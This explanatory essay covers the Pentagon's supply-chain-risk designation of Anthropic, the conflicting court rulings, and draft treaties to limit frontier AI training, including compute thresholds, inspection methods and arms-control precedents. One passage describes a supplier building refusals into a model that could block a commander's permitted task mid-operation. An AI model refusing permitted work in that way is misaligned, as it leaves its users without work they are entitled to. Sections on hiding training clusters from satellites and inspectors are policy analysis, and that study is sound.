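Competition between companies made the decision easier for the Pentagon, because one supplier's limits have little effect if the customer can quickly turn to another. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's deadline passed. OpenAI said the agreement respected similar limits, but the company accepted the principle of all lawful uses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the same pressure.

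### Conflicting court rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk. It accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behaved could be a danger.

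The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person". Anthropic complains that the Washington ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also says that the department skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

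On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems despite the California ruling.

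### Was China the reason?

The official reason was control over military operations. Hegseth mainly argued that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). For example, a commander using Claude to sort drone footage would not want to discover during a battle that the supplier considered the task forbidden. Anthropic told the California court that it could not switch off or change a model once the military had installed it on its own secure networks. But the company could build refusals into a model before delivery, so the Pentagon's worry had some basis.

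Competition with China was part of the public argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, told CBS News in February that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing. In his January strategy, Hegseth also treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly controlled AI. Rivalry helps explain why the department wanted fewer restrictions, but not why it punished Anthropic, or at least not well, because excluding one of the best American models from military systems does not help the United States keep up with China.

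A more basic disagreement was over who decides how the military may use AI. Pentagon policy has required human judgement over the use of force since 2012, and federal law already restricts surveillance of Americans, so the department could have accepted much of what Anthropic wanted without changing what it did. It objected to giving a private company a say. It has a democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, but the argument is weaker because elected governments have not yet written detailed rules for using AI in either area.

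Limits set by companies are also a poor way to reassure a rival state. Chinese officials cannot count on an American company's terms of use if the Pentagon can replace the company within hours. American officials have even less reason to rely on a Chinese company's terms, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

However, the phrase "any lawful use" makes what a military contract permits depend on the law. No treaty in force specifically bans weapons that find and attack people without human intervention, so the phrase allows them as long as their use complies with existing law. If the United States joined a treaty that banned such weapons, the phrase would rule them out in every contract that used it, whichever company supplied the model.

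## Draft treaties, verification and legal clarity between rivals

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, though researchers have drafted several. To restrain rivals, such a treaty would have to make clear to each of them what it may do and what the other has promised not to do. That takes five things:

- a definition of the forbidden act that both sides have signed
- a threshold that inspectors can measure
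- a duty to notify the other side, with a deadline
- a way to check
- consequences that both sides know in advance

Suppose American satellites find a large new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Today China has no duty to tell the United States what it is for. American officials might assume the worst and speed up their own programme, even if the building only serves a shopping site. Under a treaty with all five features, China would have declared the site, inspectors could count its chips, and both governments would know how much training there would breach the treaty. China would gain too, since it could run the data centre without alarming Washington. The US–China incident channel, by comparison, has no public threshold for what either side must report.

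### What existing law requires

Under the existing law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for breaches of its obligations by its organs, such as its army, and by private parties acting on its instructions or under its control. It must stop the breach and repair the damage. An accident at an independent AI company would not normally count as an act of the state.

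A state must also take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other states. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farmland across the American border, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. By analogy, the United States might be responsible if it knew that an American laboratory was careless but did nothing, and the laboratory's model then shut down an Indian power grid. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about the danger to humanity.

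These rules give AI developers little guidance. A laboratory cannot tell from the phrase "reasonable care" how large a model it may train or which tests it must run, and a government cannot tell when it must warn its neighbours. The Trail tribunal had a similar problem and solved it by setting limits on the smelter's sulphur emissions in its decision. Nobody has written equivalent limits for AI, so the United States and China could each let a company train a dangerous model and still claim to have taken reasonable care.

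### The 2025 draft agreement

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out 15 articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

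| Article | Main rule |
|---|---|
| I–II: aim and definitions | No party develops superintelligence or lets anyone under its jurisdiction do so |
| III: institutions | An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus; a technical body does the daily work |
| IV: training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| V: existing chips | Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips is in a declared, monitored site |
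| VI: new chips | Monitors follow chips from the factory to a declared site; parties normally refuse sales to outsiders |
| VII: use of chips | Continuous checks; owners switch off chips that inspectors cannot check adequately |
| VIII–IX: research | Controls or bans on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train |
| X: information | Intelligence, protection for whistleblowers, and up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country |
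| XI: disputes | An accused party replies within 36 hours and explains itself within five days; a breach can lead to sanctions or loss of hardware |
| XII: protective actions | Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort |
| XIII–XIV: review | Tests of permitted models; the Council makes amendments; a conference every three years |
| XV: withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and removal or disabling of large chip clusters |

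The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they intended. An accuser would only have to prove the number of operations used in training. The research rules are much less clear, because they cover work that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and officials would have to decide what that means.

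The weakest part of the draft is the Council's voting rule. The Council has two members and decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto a short-notice inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council's members vote to stop it.

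A party blocked by a veto could still act alone. Article XII lets it use cyberattacks or military force against a forbidden project if it has "credible evidence", and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Outside emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Even so, the article is legally doubtful. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States disagree about how early a threatened state may strike, but training a model is far from an armed attack. The parties also cannot authorise themselves to use force against a country that has not joined the treaty.

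Leaving the draft treaty would be harder than leaving earlier arms treaties. A departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters while inspectors watched. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets a departing state keep what it has built. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A great power that had decided to leave the draft treaty might refuse to comply, and a cautious one might not join a treaty that is so hard to leave.

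### One training run under the draft

Suppose a company in Bengaluru rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days to train a language model.

1. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of full speed, a realistic figure for training, it does 3.96 × 10¹⁴.
2. The 1,000 chips together do 3.96 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they do 3.42 × 10²² operations a day.
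4. In 30 days they do 1.03 × 10²⁴.

The draft would ban this run because the total passes 10²⁴ operations on the last day. If the company stopped after 29 days, the run would be legal but would still need approval, since it passes 10²² operations in about seven hours. Before starting, the company would have to submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only methods on an official list. If it switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, it would reach the limit in about 15 days, because the draft counts those operations in full.

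The limit is strict by current standards. The EU's threshold for extra duties is ten times higher, and DeepSeek's V3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the leading models of 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Other drafters chose very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals and reports absolute limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Under the highest limit, the Bengaluru company could keep training for 80 years. A numerical limit makes a breach easy to recognise, but experts do not know which number separates safe models from dangerous ones.

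### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then establish what they were being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describe the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
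| Chip inventories | Missing or undeclared chips | Counting at declared sites could start now; following every new chip needs a new system | Where a country keeps its computing power, and how much it has |
| Data-centre inspection | Removed chips, false declarations and some forbidden training | Visits and cameras could start now; rerunning a company's work needs computers that both sides trust | Site layouts and, in deeper checks, code, data and model weights |
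| On-chip records | What a chip has computed, or roughly where it is | Probably two to five years for versions that resist tampering by a state | Little if the security works, but a flaw could expose whatever the chip processes |
| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites, especially large ones | In use now | Whatever the spies find, and their own sources if they share the evidence |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Simple to set up, with uncertain results | Whatever the informant reveals, including secrets unrelated to the treaty |

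Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest. About a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters like the one in Bengaluru.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. A laboratory could therefore break the draft's limit within a month in a building that satellites would probably miss. If the limit were 10²⁷, breaking it within a year would require about 80,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. A low limit leaves a wider safety margin but is harder to enforce,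 and enforcement depends more on inventories and informants than on satellites.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they do not need to watch every calculation. Over 30 days, 1,000 chips can run for a total of 720,000 chip-hours. If the owner can prove that 700,000 of those were used for permitted work, such as answering users' questions, the remaining 20,000 would allow only about 3 × 10²² operations of secret training. That is above the level at which training requires approval but far below the level at which it is banned. Inspectors could check the owner's records by rerunning samples of the declared work on a computer cluster that both governments trust, although Scher and Thiergart call such a cluster "a tall order".

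They are more hopeful about a cruder method, which is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions, so the limit would make large training runs impractical but still let a company serve its customers. Inspectors would check the cables and would not need to see the code.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious work. It expected only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then, which may help explain why governments in Geneva have not asked for inspections of autonomous weapons. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, concluded that verification methods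 still vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### Nuclear inspections and the biological weapons ban

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. It also has a measurable threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which it assumes a state might make a bomb. Cameras and seals work because nuclear material, like AI chips, is physical and hard to make.

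In the 1980s, however, inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

IAEA inspections are compulsory mainly for states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent for two leading AI powers. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections, shows that rivals can sometimes verify a limit without full access to each other's facilities. At certain missile factories, inspectors at the gate could weigh departing lorries, and in some cases x-ray them, but could not enter the factories.

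The number of inspections can be as contentious as the method. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and both were political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. The two sides left underground tests out of the treaty. Negotiators would probably haggle in the same way over the AI draft's 20 inspections a year.

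The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a state can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. The United States, the UK, China, India and every EU member have joined the convention, which is a binding ban on a whole class of weapons. But it has no inspectors and sets no limits on quantities. A stock of germs is legal if it has a peaceful purpose. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

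States spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the result in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose biodefence and commercial secrets. American officials could easily raise the same objections to inspections of AI laboratories.

Training a frontier AI model, like building a nuclear weapon, requires scarce equipment that inspectors can count. But a model also resembles a pathogen in that it has many peaceful uses, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside what its owner intends. If developers learn to train dangerous models on a few chips, AI will become more like biology, and a treaty that depends on counting chips will stop working.

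### Efficient algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in four years a dozen chips could do in a month what 1,000 chips do in a month now, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that better training data has a similar effect, so limiting computation would not by itself pause progress.

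This is why the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, a few hundred of them critical, so interviews and informants might reveal a secret programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which inspectors could monitor. But it predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research, and inspectors would learn little from interviewing people who no longer do the work.

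The draft is already out of date on this point. It concentrates on the training of new models because, in August 2025, existing models were judged probably not capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. By June 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code. A treaty signed now would also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check than training.

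A pause could also become harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which countries keep adding computing power. The more they have, the faster a cheater can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time others have to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. The draft lets the Council limit chip production, which would slow the growth in computing power but also hold back the industry that both governments are trying to build up.

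### Would China and the United States accept it?

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust. China would still have to let somebody verify compliance, so Chatham House's objection that China cannot expose its model weights applies here too.

That objection is strong against the draft as written. A Chinese company training even a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data and hand over copies of the model on request. The draft offers some protection, since inspectors could not take data away and military sites could have more automated checks. A simpler treaty that banned only the largest training runs would avoid much of the problem, because inspectors could rely on chip counts and slow connections and would rarely need to see a model. But it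 would give less warning of dangerous progress below the limit.

China may object more to the terms than to the inspections. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. Gan's model gives China some reason to worry. In the model, a follower learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests. Scher and colleagues, however, list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of their own plan. Each government could therefore think the treaty favours the other.

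The United States might also refuse to let a treaty restrict its companies, though it has accepted something similar before. In 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, although the treaty lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The chemical industry had supported it, and some AI companies now say they want common limits. But the convention restricted little of the chemical industry's business, whereas the AI draft would ban the leading laboratories' main activity and give Chinese inspectors a veto over smaller projects. The draft's research ban might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb could have clarified how far the government may suppress dangerous knowledge, but the government dropped it before the Supreme Court could rule.

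Historical precedent is also against the drafters. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The biological weapons ban fits this pattern, since the United States gave up germ weapons but kept its nuclear ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the draft's lead author replies that superintelligence is different because it could kill its builders as well as everyone else. If leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to cheat. But the argument will not persuade a government that trusts its engineers to keep control, and the two-state example showed that the less worried side decides whether an agreement holds.

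### India, the UK and the EU

The draft invites every country to join but initially gives only the United States and China seats on the Council. Those two could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent, whereas an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it. An Indian company would need American and Chinese permission for a medium-sized training run, while India would have no vote on the rules. India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty over a similar inequality.

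Scher and colleagues reply that a small Council can act quickly and could admit more members later. They also expect the two powers to attract other countries by offering access to chips and, if necessary, to pressure them with sanctions. India imports its advanced chips, so it would find it hard to refuse. The UK might resent losing its say over how its laboratories use AI.

The EU has more bargaining power because monitoring of chip production would be much weaker without the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Monitoring would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

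The two powers could offer India, the UK and the EU seats on the Council, but the consensus rule would let each new member veto inspections and findings of breach. A larger Council would work better with majority voting, though the United States and China would then have to accept that other states could outvote them on the security of their own laboratories.
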